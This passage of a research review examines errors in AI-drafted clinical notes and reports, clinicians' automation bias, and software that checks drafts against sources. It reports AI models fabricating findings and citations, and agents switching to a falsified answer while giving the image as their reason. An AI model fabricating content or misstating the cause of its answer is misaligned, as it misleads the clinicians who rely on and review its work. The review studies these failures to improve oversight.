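The human notes scored higher on all five visits. The gap was widest for a back pain visit, where the human notes scored 43.8 and the AI scribes' notes scored 20.3, according to HealthDay (2026). That recording had loud background noise. For the two visits with accented speakers, the gap was about three points and could have been due to chance, according to *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a press report that the blog Awesome Capital reposted.

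A small trial in a real outpatient clinic found the opposite. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, evaluators scored 18 pairs of notes on a similar scale with a maximum of 40. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06, and the clinicians' averaged 34.6. The scribe's notes scored higher on thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

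The disagreement most likely arose because the human notes differed. Reddy's participants wrote theirs outside a working clinic, without its time pressure, while the trial used notes from ordinary practice. A scribe's notes may well be fuller than a hurried doctor's but poorer than those of a doctor with time to spare. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle the question, and quality scores are an imprecise way to look for errors, because a clear, well-organised note can score highly and still contain the wrong drug name. The scale may not be reliable either. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency department notes in which two raters' scores for the same notes barely correlated (0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match).

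Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), who all have ties to the vendor of the AI scribe they tested, compared its notes with physicians' notes in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. Physicians and the scribe each wrote notes from recordings of 97 visits, and reviewers found fabrications in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. Either physicians also write down things the recording doesn't support, or the reviewers were too quick to call a statement a fabrication, in which case both percentages are too high.

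### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The lowest well-known figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a vendor. Fifty doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models and found fabrications in 1.47% of them. They also found that the notes omitted information from 3.45% of transcript sentences.

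The 1.47% fabrication rate is a share of sentences, so it can't be compared directly with a rate of one note in three. If each note has 30 sentences and fabrications fall at random, about 36% of notes will contain at least one. The share will be lower if fabrications cluster in a few notes. The fabrication and omission rates also can't be added together, because fabrications are measured as a share of the note and omissions as a share of the conversation.

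In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe to generate 7,545 notes from real visits and assessed 356 of their own. The physicians reported an accidental omission in 18% of the notes they assessed. This is probably an undercount, since they had to notice what was missing from notes about their own patients.

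| Study | What the rate counts | Result | Who decided what was an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with any error | 31.3% | AI models told to reject doubtful cases | Minor errors mostly removed; 77% of the rest critical |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Vendors with an error in either of two tests | 45% fabrication, 60% wrong drug, 85% missing mental health details | Medical professionals scoring bids | Not graded |
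| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences | 1.47% of note sentences fabricated, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted | Doctors labelling each sentence | Not separated in these rates |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with an accidental omission | 18% | Physicians judging their own notes | Not separated in this rate |
| Palm and colleagues | Notes with a fabrication | 31% (physicians' notes: 20%) | Clinical experts answering one yes-or-no question | Not separated in this rate |

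The studies also define errors differently, so converting every figure to the same unit wouldn't make them comparable. If a patient describes a burning pain after meals and the note says "symptoms consistent with reflux", which nobody said aloud, one reviewer might call this a fabrication and another a reasonable inference. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which accepting reasonable inferences cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. Reported fabrication rates in research on medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Much of that range may come from differences in how the studies count errors.

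The severity of errors varies just as much. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested summaries of 100 emergency visits by two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The summaries contained fabrications and omissions, but the average error had a low potential for harm. By contrast, The Hospitalist reports that a 2025 study of five AI scribes by Taylor Anderson and colleagues found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. The emergency summaries condensed notes that a clinician had already written, while the scribes worked from speech, which gives them more chances to make errors.

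The most nearly comparable figures are Taylor's 18% and the 15.4% of notes in which Fox and colleagues found an omission, since both count notes. They are similar, but physicians reviewing their own work and AI models told to reject doubtful cases might produce similar figures for different reasons.

When a vendor quotes an error rate, a hospital should ask what the rate is a percentage of, what counted as an error and what instructions the reviewers had. A better way to compare two products is to run both on the same consultations and have the same reviewers check the notes under the same rules.

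### Why omissions are harder to see

Audits by human reviewers mostly find that omissions are the most common error. In the audits that Fox and colleagues compare, omissions make up 54% to 86% of all errors. Their own count puts the share at only 23.1%. They attribute the difference to their method, in which models classified 24.6% of suspected fabrications as real errors but only 6.1% of suspected omissions.

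A reviewer can check a suspected fabrication against the transcript, but an omission, like the nodule missing from the earlier X-ray draft, leaves no sentence to check. To find omissions, she has to go through the transcript and decide whether each fact belongs in the note. Most don't, because a note is supposed to be shorter than the conversation. Whether a missing fact matters is a clinical judgement, so even a reviewer told to reject anything doubtful can nearly always find a reason to accept the omission.

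It is also unclear when a fact counts as missing. Fox and colleagues re-examined 40 rejected omissions and found that in ten, the fact was elsewhere in the note. A drug that appears in the patient's history but not in the medication list is in the note, but a doctor who checks only the list before prescribing will miss it.

Maxim Topaz, who studies nursing and data science at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

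AI reviewers also have difficulty detecting omissions. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues summarise, language models compared notes with transcripts to identify faulty notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was missing content.

An audit that compares notes only with transcripts can't detect the omission of facts that were shown but not spoken. If a patient holds up a box of tablets and says "I take these", the name of the drug will be missing from both. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated medication histories in which giving the scribe video as well as sound removed almost all omissions.

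## Do clinicians catch the errors when they review a draft?

Clinicians miss many of the errors in the drafts they review. In the experiment closest to ordinary paperwork, primary care physicians corrected about a third of the drafts that contained errors, and three quarters of the physicians still called the drafts safe. In other experiments, clinicians caught more or fewer errors depending on the type of error and their experience.

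Few of these experiments involve documents. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found 88 on diagnosis but only 11 on documentation and administration. Much of the evidence on automation bias therefore comes from radiologists who saw a mark or a grade next to a scan, which is simpler to accept or reject than a page of text.

### Four wrong replies out of eighteen

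Joshua Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages and counted how many got through physician review. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises their 2025 study, in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area each handled 18 messages in a simulation. Each message came with a draft reply that the physician could edit before sending, and four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

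Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One reply misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four replies.

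Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each wrong reply unedited. Since at least 13 left the error in each one, at least four must have edited the reply without correcting the error, perhaps to adjust the tone or add a detail. This is a reason not to treat edits as evidence that a physician checked the draft for errors.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A hospital that had run only the survey would have concluded that the software was working well.

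All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own reply. The physicians also knew that no real patient would read what they sent, which may have made them less careful. Biro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the physicians' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If that is right, reviewers will do worse as the software gets better, since errors will be rarer. But the researchers didn't vary the share of wrong drafts, so they couldn't test this.

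*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that Biro's physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors, whereas AI reviewers do far worse on omissions. Biro's study used only four drafts containing errors, so the physicians' result could easily reflect which errors the researchers happened to choose.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

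Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, planted errors in draft reports on chest CT scans. One qualified radiologist and two residents (radiologists in training) each reported 20 scans, half from a draft and half from the standard template for a normal scan. GPT-4 made the drafts by inserting findings from the original radiologist's report into the template. In half the cases, it then introduced one to three errors, such as a false or missing finding.

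The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft, and accuracy did not measurably change. Another radiologist checked the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts (about 8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 without (about 11 in 29). This difference could be due to chance.

This is encouraging, but a study with so few errors could miss a substantial increase in risk. Acosta and colleagues also didn't report how many of the planted errors survived, so the catch rate is unknown. Their drafts were probably better than a real product's, because apart from the planted errors they repeated what a radiologist had already found. Four of the seven authors work part-time for the vendor a2z Radiology AI.

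The platform highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not. This would help a reader notice a false finding, but the platform had nothing to highlight where a finding was missing.

The best-known demonstration of automation bias in radiology is an older experiment with mammograms. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

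| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. However, the experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. If correct suggestions raised their scores, the difference between the two overstates the harm done by wrong ones.

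AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers examined mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with commercial AI software that marked suspicious areas. When the software had missed a cancer, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI.

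The readers coped better with false alarms. When the software marked an area in a healthy breast, they correctly cleared 39% of cases with AI and 21% without it. They could examine a mark and dismiss it, but they had nothing to question when a mark was missing.

Chen's two results may also have a simpler cause, which is that readers became generally less inclined to call patients back. In both results, readers called fewer cases suspicious in the second round. Such a shift would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, even if they had ignored the individual marks. Eye-tracking provides some evidence that the readers searched less, but the difference was small. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without.

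False alarms can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on scans where some of the software's marks were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the false marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

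Experience therefore helps, but it didn't fully protect Dratsch's radiologists. How easily a clinician can check the output probably matters too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify independently. This could be a particular problem for clinicians using scribes that delete their recordings.

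### How much checking happens in practice?

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital and medical university in Timișoara, Romania. Of these, 56 used a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly for referral and discharge letters. They reported checking an average of 70% of the chatbot's outputs line by line before adding them to the record.

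The true figure may be lower, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. Reading line by line also may not include checking each line against the chart. A doctor can read every word of a discharge letter and still miss a dose that differs from the one prescribed.

Of the staff who used the tools, 64% had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less, though the link was modest (a correlation of −0.31, where −1 would mean that more trust always went with less checking). The survey can't show whether trust leads people to check less, or whether people who check a lot find more errors and lose trust.

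Evidence from patient messages suggests that clinicians screen out bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded. Some subtle errors, such as failing to send a patient for more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. This is weak evidence that clinicians overlook such errors, because the largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts. The checker also assessed the drafts before editing, so clinicians may have corrected some of the errors.

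A live trial found no sign that doctors copied an AI's assessment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell which notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. This is reassuring about wholesale copying but less informative about errors, because a physician who copied a correct assessment would write much the same note as one who reached it alone.

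### When reviewers accept more drafts over time

Radiologists may accept more drafts as they get used to the software. In a study in the journal JACR, Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues had five radiologists review AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays. The share of drafts they accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2% during the experiment, while their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*.

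The radiologists may have been learning how to review the drafts. A new user rewrites correct sentences that aren't in her style and double-checks findings that the software nearly always gets right. With practice she stops doing both and spends her time on the findings it tends to get wrong. She accepts more drafts and works faster without missing more errors.

Complacency would also lead a clinician to accept more drafts and work faster. After a few dozen good drafts, she starts skimming the text and only glancing at the image, and some of the additional drafts she accepts are wrong.

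To tell learning from complacency, researchers need to know which drafts were right, because both can raise the acceptance rate by the same amount. In an invented example, 70 of every 100 drafts are right, and a radiologist at first accepts 50 right drafts and 5 wrong ones. A month later, her acceptance rate has risen from 55% to 60%. She has learned if she now accepts 59 right drafts and 1 wrong one, but has become complacent if she accepts 50 right drafts and 10 wrong ones.

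Hong and colleagues caution that the greater willingness to accept drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. They call for studies in real clinics to find out whether long exposure to AI drafts changes what radiologists will accept. The radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones, so they weren't approving everything.

A hospital could run the same comparison by planting errors in a few drafts during a reviewer's first week and again some months later. It would have to keep the planted errors out of patients' records.

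### How much editing do drafts need?

Correcting a draft takes time, so one that needs a lot of rewriting may not be worth having. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much clinicians would edit drafted replies to patients at Dartmouth Health, a rural US health system. They trained models on about 144,000 of 146,000 past conversations and drew their test cases from the remaining 2,000.

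They didn't watch anyone edit. Instead, a language model compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message, and identified which parts matched, which the clinician would have to delete and which she would have to add. From this they calculated two shares:

- Precision, the share of the draft that the clinician could keep.
- Recall, the share of her intended reply that the draft already contained.

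Seegmiller and colleagues combined precision and recall into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 25–26% reduction in editing.

That percentage depends on an unusual baseline. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the precision and R the recall, and it equals the share of edits saved compared with deleting the entire draft and writing the reply from scratch. A clinician working without AI has no draft to delete.

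The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. For a reply that needs ten statements, these averages imply a draft of about 21. The clinician would read them all, keep 4, delete 17, and write the missing 6 herself. Deleting is quicker than writing, so she may still save time, but the score doesn't show whether she does.

A draft can also score low without being bad. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, that reply scored only 0.24. Clinicians differ too much in what they choose to tell patients for any single draft to suit them all.

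The models did have a consistent weakness in that they gave answers when a clinician would have asked for more information. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies, but models without special instructions or training did so in only 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checked only whether the AI's sentence was true could have left it in.

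Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if physicians edit less than 30% of it. The team has not yet measured editing time. Studies of drafting software in use have found small or inconsistent time savings. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that NYU clinicians replied about 20 seconds (7%) faster with drafts, though reviewing and editing might offset the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

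### How many errors reach the record?

The number of wrong documents that reach the record depends on how often the software makes errors and how often reviewers catch them. If a share e of drafts contain an error, and reviewers catch and correct a share d of those drafts, then the share that reaches the record with an error is:

e × (1 − d)

If software drafts 1,000 notes, with an error rate of e = 0.30 and a detection rate of d = 0.60 (both numbers are invented), 300 notes will be wrong. Reviewers will correct 180 of them and miss 120. If they caught only a third, as the physicians in Biro's study did, 200 wrong notes would remain.

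Published catch rates vary too much to give one realistic value for d. Besides Biro's result, Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them caught 50.4% of omissions. In another study, radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, with a range of 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to catch than missing facts because a sentence with a word missing often makes no sense.

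The share of drafts that reviewers check sets an upper limit on d. If the Romanian staff really check 70% of their documents, and the unchecked ones are no more accurate than the rest, they can't catch more than 70% of the wrong ones. If they also miss half the errors in the documents they check, d is 0.35.

The formula treats a note as either right or wrong. When a note contains two errors, a reviewer has to find both to make it right. If she has a 60% chance of finding each one, independently of the other, she will fully correct 36% of such notes. The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers add while editing.

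If 0.30 of 1,000 draft notes contain errors and reviewers catch 0.60 of those, 120 wrong notes remain. Halving the software's error rate to 0.15 would reduce that number to 60, as would raising the catch rate to 0.80. But the two rates may be linked. If the error rate halves and reviewers relax because errors have become rarer, their catch rate might fall to 0.30. That would leave 105 wrong notes, only 15 fewer than before the software improved.

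### What helps, and what does it cost?

One proposed remedy is for clinicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms and then reconsidered their grades after seeing AI output. They changed some grades because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. This trust was also the main reason when they changed only how confident they felt. Forming a view first gives clinicians something to compare the draft with, but they can still abandon that view without looking at the image again.

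How much time this remedy would add depends on how drafts save time. In the experiment by Acosta and colleagues, drafts saved a median of 138 seconds per CT scan. Radiologists who read the scan first would keep most of that saving if it came from typing less, but they would lose it, and arguably should, if it came from spending less time on the scan.

Requiring clinicians to edit the text themselves can also prevent errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, or telling the software what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. A product that lets doctors revise a note by voice command may therefore save effort but make the note less accurate.

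Software can also check the draft and show the clinician what might be missing. Fox and colleagues built a checker that lists the facts in a consultation transcript and looks for each one in the note. It flagged 24.6% of notes with one planted omission and 2.7% of complete notes. Among notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 51.7% of those with a known omission, but also 22.4% of those in which an earlier search had found nothing wrong. Some of the flags in this last group may be correct, since the earlier search could have missed omissions, but a clinician would have to check every one. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether clinicians act on the flags.

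Warnings may not be enough to make clinicians catch an AI system's errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. Explanations of the output don't consistently reduce automation bias either, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

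There is less evidence on training. According to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch has suggested teaching users how a system reasons, showing them the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his mammography experiment didn't test any of these. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that AI helps doctors more when they are also trained to use it. That work concerns diagnosis, and doctors who diagnose better with AI don't necessarily find more errors in a note. Stoiacovici and colleagues say that checking can be taught, but their survey didn't test a training course.

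A hospital can use the formula to estimate how much clinician time a remedy takes for each error it prevents. Suppose a compulsory check adds one minute to each of the 1,000 notes and raises the catch rate from 0.60 to 0.80 (again, invented numbers). The check would take almost 17 hours in total and prevent 60 wrong notes, or about 17 minutes per note prevented. That is a long time for correcting the date of a visit, but well justified for removing a false aspirin allergy. The hospital could therefore limit the compulsory check to the parts of a note where errors do the most harm, such as drugs, doses and allergies.

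## Can each statement in a report be checked against its source?

A reviewer can trace most statements in a draft to a source, such as a passage in the transcript, an entry in the record, a region of the image or a published paper. Software can save her the search by linking each statement to its source. She still has to read the source, because it may be on the right topic but not support the statement, or may itself be wrong.

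Provenance is the record of which source each statement came from, and grounding is whether that source supports the statement. A draft can have a recorded source for every statement even when many of those sources don't support the statements.

### From a sentence to its source

The software first splits the draft into claims small enough to be true or false on their own. "Takes warfarin 5 mg daily for atrial fibrillation" contains a drug, a dose, a frequency and a reason. If the software checks the sentence as a whole, a record that lists warfarin at 3 mg looks like a good match. But splitting can lose context, such as whether "chest pain on exertion" was listed under the patient's symptoms or her father's history.

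Next, the software attaches each claim to a source. The drafting model can record its sources as it writes, or a separate program can search for a matching passage afterwards. A later search finds text that agrees with the claim, which may not be where the claim came from. That is enough for a reviewer checking whether the claim is true, but less useful to an engineer investigating why the model made a mistake.

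The software then tests whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. Finally, it shows the reviewer the claim next to the source. For the invented X-ray draft, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazy opacity in the right lower lung | Lower right lung on tonight's film | Supported |
| Unchanged from the previous examination | None, since the software received no earlier film | Unsupported |
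| Heart size is normal | Width of the heart compared with the width of the chest | Supported |
| No pleural effusion | Both lung bases, where fluid would collect | Supported |

This exposes the fabricated "unchanged" without anyone opening the archive, but it doesn't reveal the missing nodule. To find omissions, software has to work from the source to the draft, as the checker by Fox and colleagues does with transcripts. For an X-ray, the software would have to find the nodule in the image, which the drafting model failed to do.

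The linked passage has to be long enough to include any correction, such as the clinician's change of mind about the thumb spica. Checking a note against a transcript also won't catch speech recognition errors. If the software transcribed "sixteen hours" as "ten minutes", the note will match the transcript, and readers can find the error only by listening to the recording.

### Contours and heat maps

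Linking a statement in a report to an image is harder than linking it to text, because pointing at a region doesn't show what the software concluded from it. Heo and colleagues, in their review of heart ultrasound, distinguish an output that a clinician can verify from one that the software only explains afterwards.

One verifiable output is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Software can trace the chamber's inner wall when the chamber is fullest and when it is emptiest, then calculate the fraction from the two outlines. A cardiologist can see whether the outlines follow the wall. If one doesn't, she can redraw it and get a new number.

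A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Suppose a model reports severe narrowing of the aortic valve and the map is brightest over the valve. This suggests that the model used the right part of the picture, but the map could look the same if the narrowing were only mild. (Whether the map even reflects what the model did is a separate problem.)

Besides contours, Heo and colleagues list other elements a clinician can inspect, including the software's identification of the camera view, its outline of the blood-flow curve, an image quality score and an explicit alert when the analysis fails. They recommend that language models draft structured reports only from measurements that clinicians have already verified, which would give each number in the text a checked source. Their argument is convincing, but it comes from a narrative review, and it would take an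 experiment to show whether cardiologists catch more errors with contours than with heat maps.

### Software that checks the draft

Clinicians have little time to open every link, so researchers have built software that compares statements with their sources. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for text about a patient. According to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifying Facts in LLM-Generated Clinical Text with Electronic Health Records*, the checker splits the text into short propositions, retrieves relevant entries from the patient's record for each one and has a language model judge whether those entries support it. The test data consist of labelled propositions from summaries of hospital stays, and researchers can request them through PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

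*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) reports that VeriFact agreed with clinicians on 92.7% of its verdicts. High agreement is easy to reach when most propositions are supported. If the record supported 90% of them, a program that accepted every proposition would agree with clinicians 90% of the time and catch none of the unsupported ones. A hospital would need to know what share of unsupported propositions VeriFact finds. The record can also be wrong, and this kind of checker will confirm an error that the draft copied from it.

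Some statements need to be checked against two sources. An AI system might state that a patient has no cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and cite a reference article. The article has to support the statement's medical content, and the patient's own radiology report has to match the statement. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* that a checker which reads only the article gives the same verdict whether the patient's heart is normal or enlarged.

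BRACE is a framework for training checkers that read both the patient's report and the cited reference text. It combines 4,095 sets of X-ray findings from an American hospital with text from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. For each finding, it produces examples in which both sources support the statement, the patient's report contradicts it, or the cited text doesn't support it. Software labelled the examples, and two radiologists who labelled a sample agreed with the software almost as closely as with each other.

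Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues then tested 42 checkers and a simple word-frequency program on X-ray reports from five public collections and on statements written by AI. They set each checker's threshold so that it accepted 90% of the properly supported examples in their main test set, and then counted how many bad statements it let through:

| Type of checker | Accepted although the patient's report contradicted the statement | Accepted although the citation didn't support the statement |
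|---|---|---|
| Trained with BRACE | 24% on average | 17% on average |
| Trained without contradicted examples | 83% on average | Not compared here |
| General language models without extra training | 23% to 38% | 83% on average |

The general language models compared the statement with the patient's report but mostly ignored the citation. The checkers trained without contradicted examples did the opposite but still passed the usual tests, in which researchers remove or swap the citation and see whether the score drops. The word-frequency program also passed, although it never received the patient's report. It scored 0.966 on the main test set (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), higher than every general language model. A buyer who sees a high score should therefore ask whether the vendor tested the same statement on two patients for whom the right answer differs.

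BRACE did less well on harder material. The trained checkers accepted 27% to 58% of the contradicted statements from six report-writing models. They accepted 24% to 73% of the contradictions in which the AI described a finding that the patient's report didn't mention. They also rejected many correct statements when the supporting text came from articles that weren't used in training.

More basically, BRACE compares the statement with a finished radiology report, and the radiologist with the 71-year-old's film hasn't written one yet. A checker like this could review an AI's answers about an examination that already has a report, or help with a later audit, but she can't use it to check whether tonight's draft is right.

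### Citations that look right

A cited paper may exist but have nothing to do with the statement. Ahmed and colleagues gave language models 36 clinical scenarios about nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse, then checked every article number the models cited against PubMed, the main database of medical papers. Four models that were not told to cite papers gave no relevant article numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the three models told to cite a paper for every claim. Of the 577 different article numbers it gave, 15% led to relevant papers, 79% to real papers in unrelated fields, and 6% to no paper.

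A clinician who checks only that the paper exists would be satisfied with most of these citations. But the models were citing from memory, and systems that search the literature can do much better. Ahmed and colleagues mention DeepRare, a system for rare diseases whose references physicians rated as accurate 95% of the time.

One option is to have a second model check the citations. Ahmed and colleagues had three older models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku) score 108 answers for verifiability from 1 to 5. The models received only the answers in the first round, and also the results of a PubMed lookup in the second.

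| Source of the answers | Score without lookup | Score with lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| Model with guideline and research text | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| Ahmed and colleagues' own system | 4.59 | 4.65 |

Without the lookup, the judges gave high scores to answers that contained no verifiable citations, so their scores reflected how well-referenced the text looked. Newer models may make this mistake less often, especially if they can open the papers, but a hospital that uses a model to monitor citations should make sure it opens them.

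Their own system stores medical facts together with the article each came from, and all 203 article numbers it cited led to relevant papers. But when GPT-4.1 compared 200 of the system's statements with the abstracts they cited, it found that the abstracts directly supported 53% and contradicted 1%. The other 46% were on topic but went beyond what the abstract stated. The paper includes these in its 99% "claim-support agreement." The full articles may support some of them, but a clinician couldn't confirm that from the abstracts alone.

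Ahmed and colleagues conclude that traceability requires a structured database, because the model given guideline and research text cited nothing verifiable. That comparison was unfair because the text came without article numbers for the model to copy.

### When the source itself is wrong

A statement can match its source perfectly and still be wrong if the source is wrong. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents, which are models that look up information and make entries on their own. Six agents worked in a simulated German radiology department with invented patients. The agents recorded whether anyone had passed on an urgent finding, prepared material for meetings about cancer treatment and updated follow-up appointments.

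There were 48 cases, and 43 of them also had a version with one misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Before each entry, the researchers applied one of three levels of checking. The first checked only basic permissions. The second added eleven fixed rules, such as that a cited source must exist and be current. The third added a language model that compared the entry with all the available documents.

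Across the six agents, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error with permissions only, 16.7% with the rules and 13.2% with the rules and the language model. The effect of the rules alone could be due to chance, but the combined reduction of about six percentage points probably isn't. Even with both checks, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document ended in a serious error.

The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of these runs, whether or not an error followed, and 58% of their seriously wrong statements cited it as the source. A link from such a statement would take the reviewer to a letter that also puts the collapsed lung on the left. She would see the mistake only if the software also showed her the department's own report, which puts it on the right. Eminovic and colleagues therefore suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source. Replacing the checking model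 with a much larger one didn't reduce errors further in the two agents they tried it with.

All the cases were synthetic, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents would go wrong in a real hospital. But old reports and careless referral letters are common enough that the problem would probably arise there too.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) is a small pilot study of agents that already had the right answer. Four of Anthropic's Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, then answered again after the researchers supplied a false finding. The finding came from an image-analysis tool that the agent could call in one condition, and from a sentence attributed to a radiologist in another.

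Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the tool supplied the false finding and in 10 of 13 when the "radiologist" did. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so almost every time in both conditions (15 and 16 of 18). The two conditions also differed in format and timing, and an agent that never called the tool never saw the false finding, so these results don't establish that stronger models defer to human experts. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. The exact rates are also unreliable because there were so few cases.

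When the agents switched to a wrong answer, they usually cited the image as their reason. Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as normally curved, then said the same diaphragm had lost its curve after it was given the false finding. A provenance record based on the agent's explanation would have listed the image as the source, even though the false finding had prompted the change.

### Why most flags are false alarms

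Errors are rare among individual sentences, so even a good checker flags mostly correct ones. Suppose 2% of sentences are wrong, and a checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. These numbers are invented. In 1,000 sentences:

- 20 are wrong, of which the checker flags 16 and misses 4.
- 980 are right, of which it flags 49.

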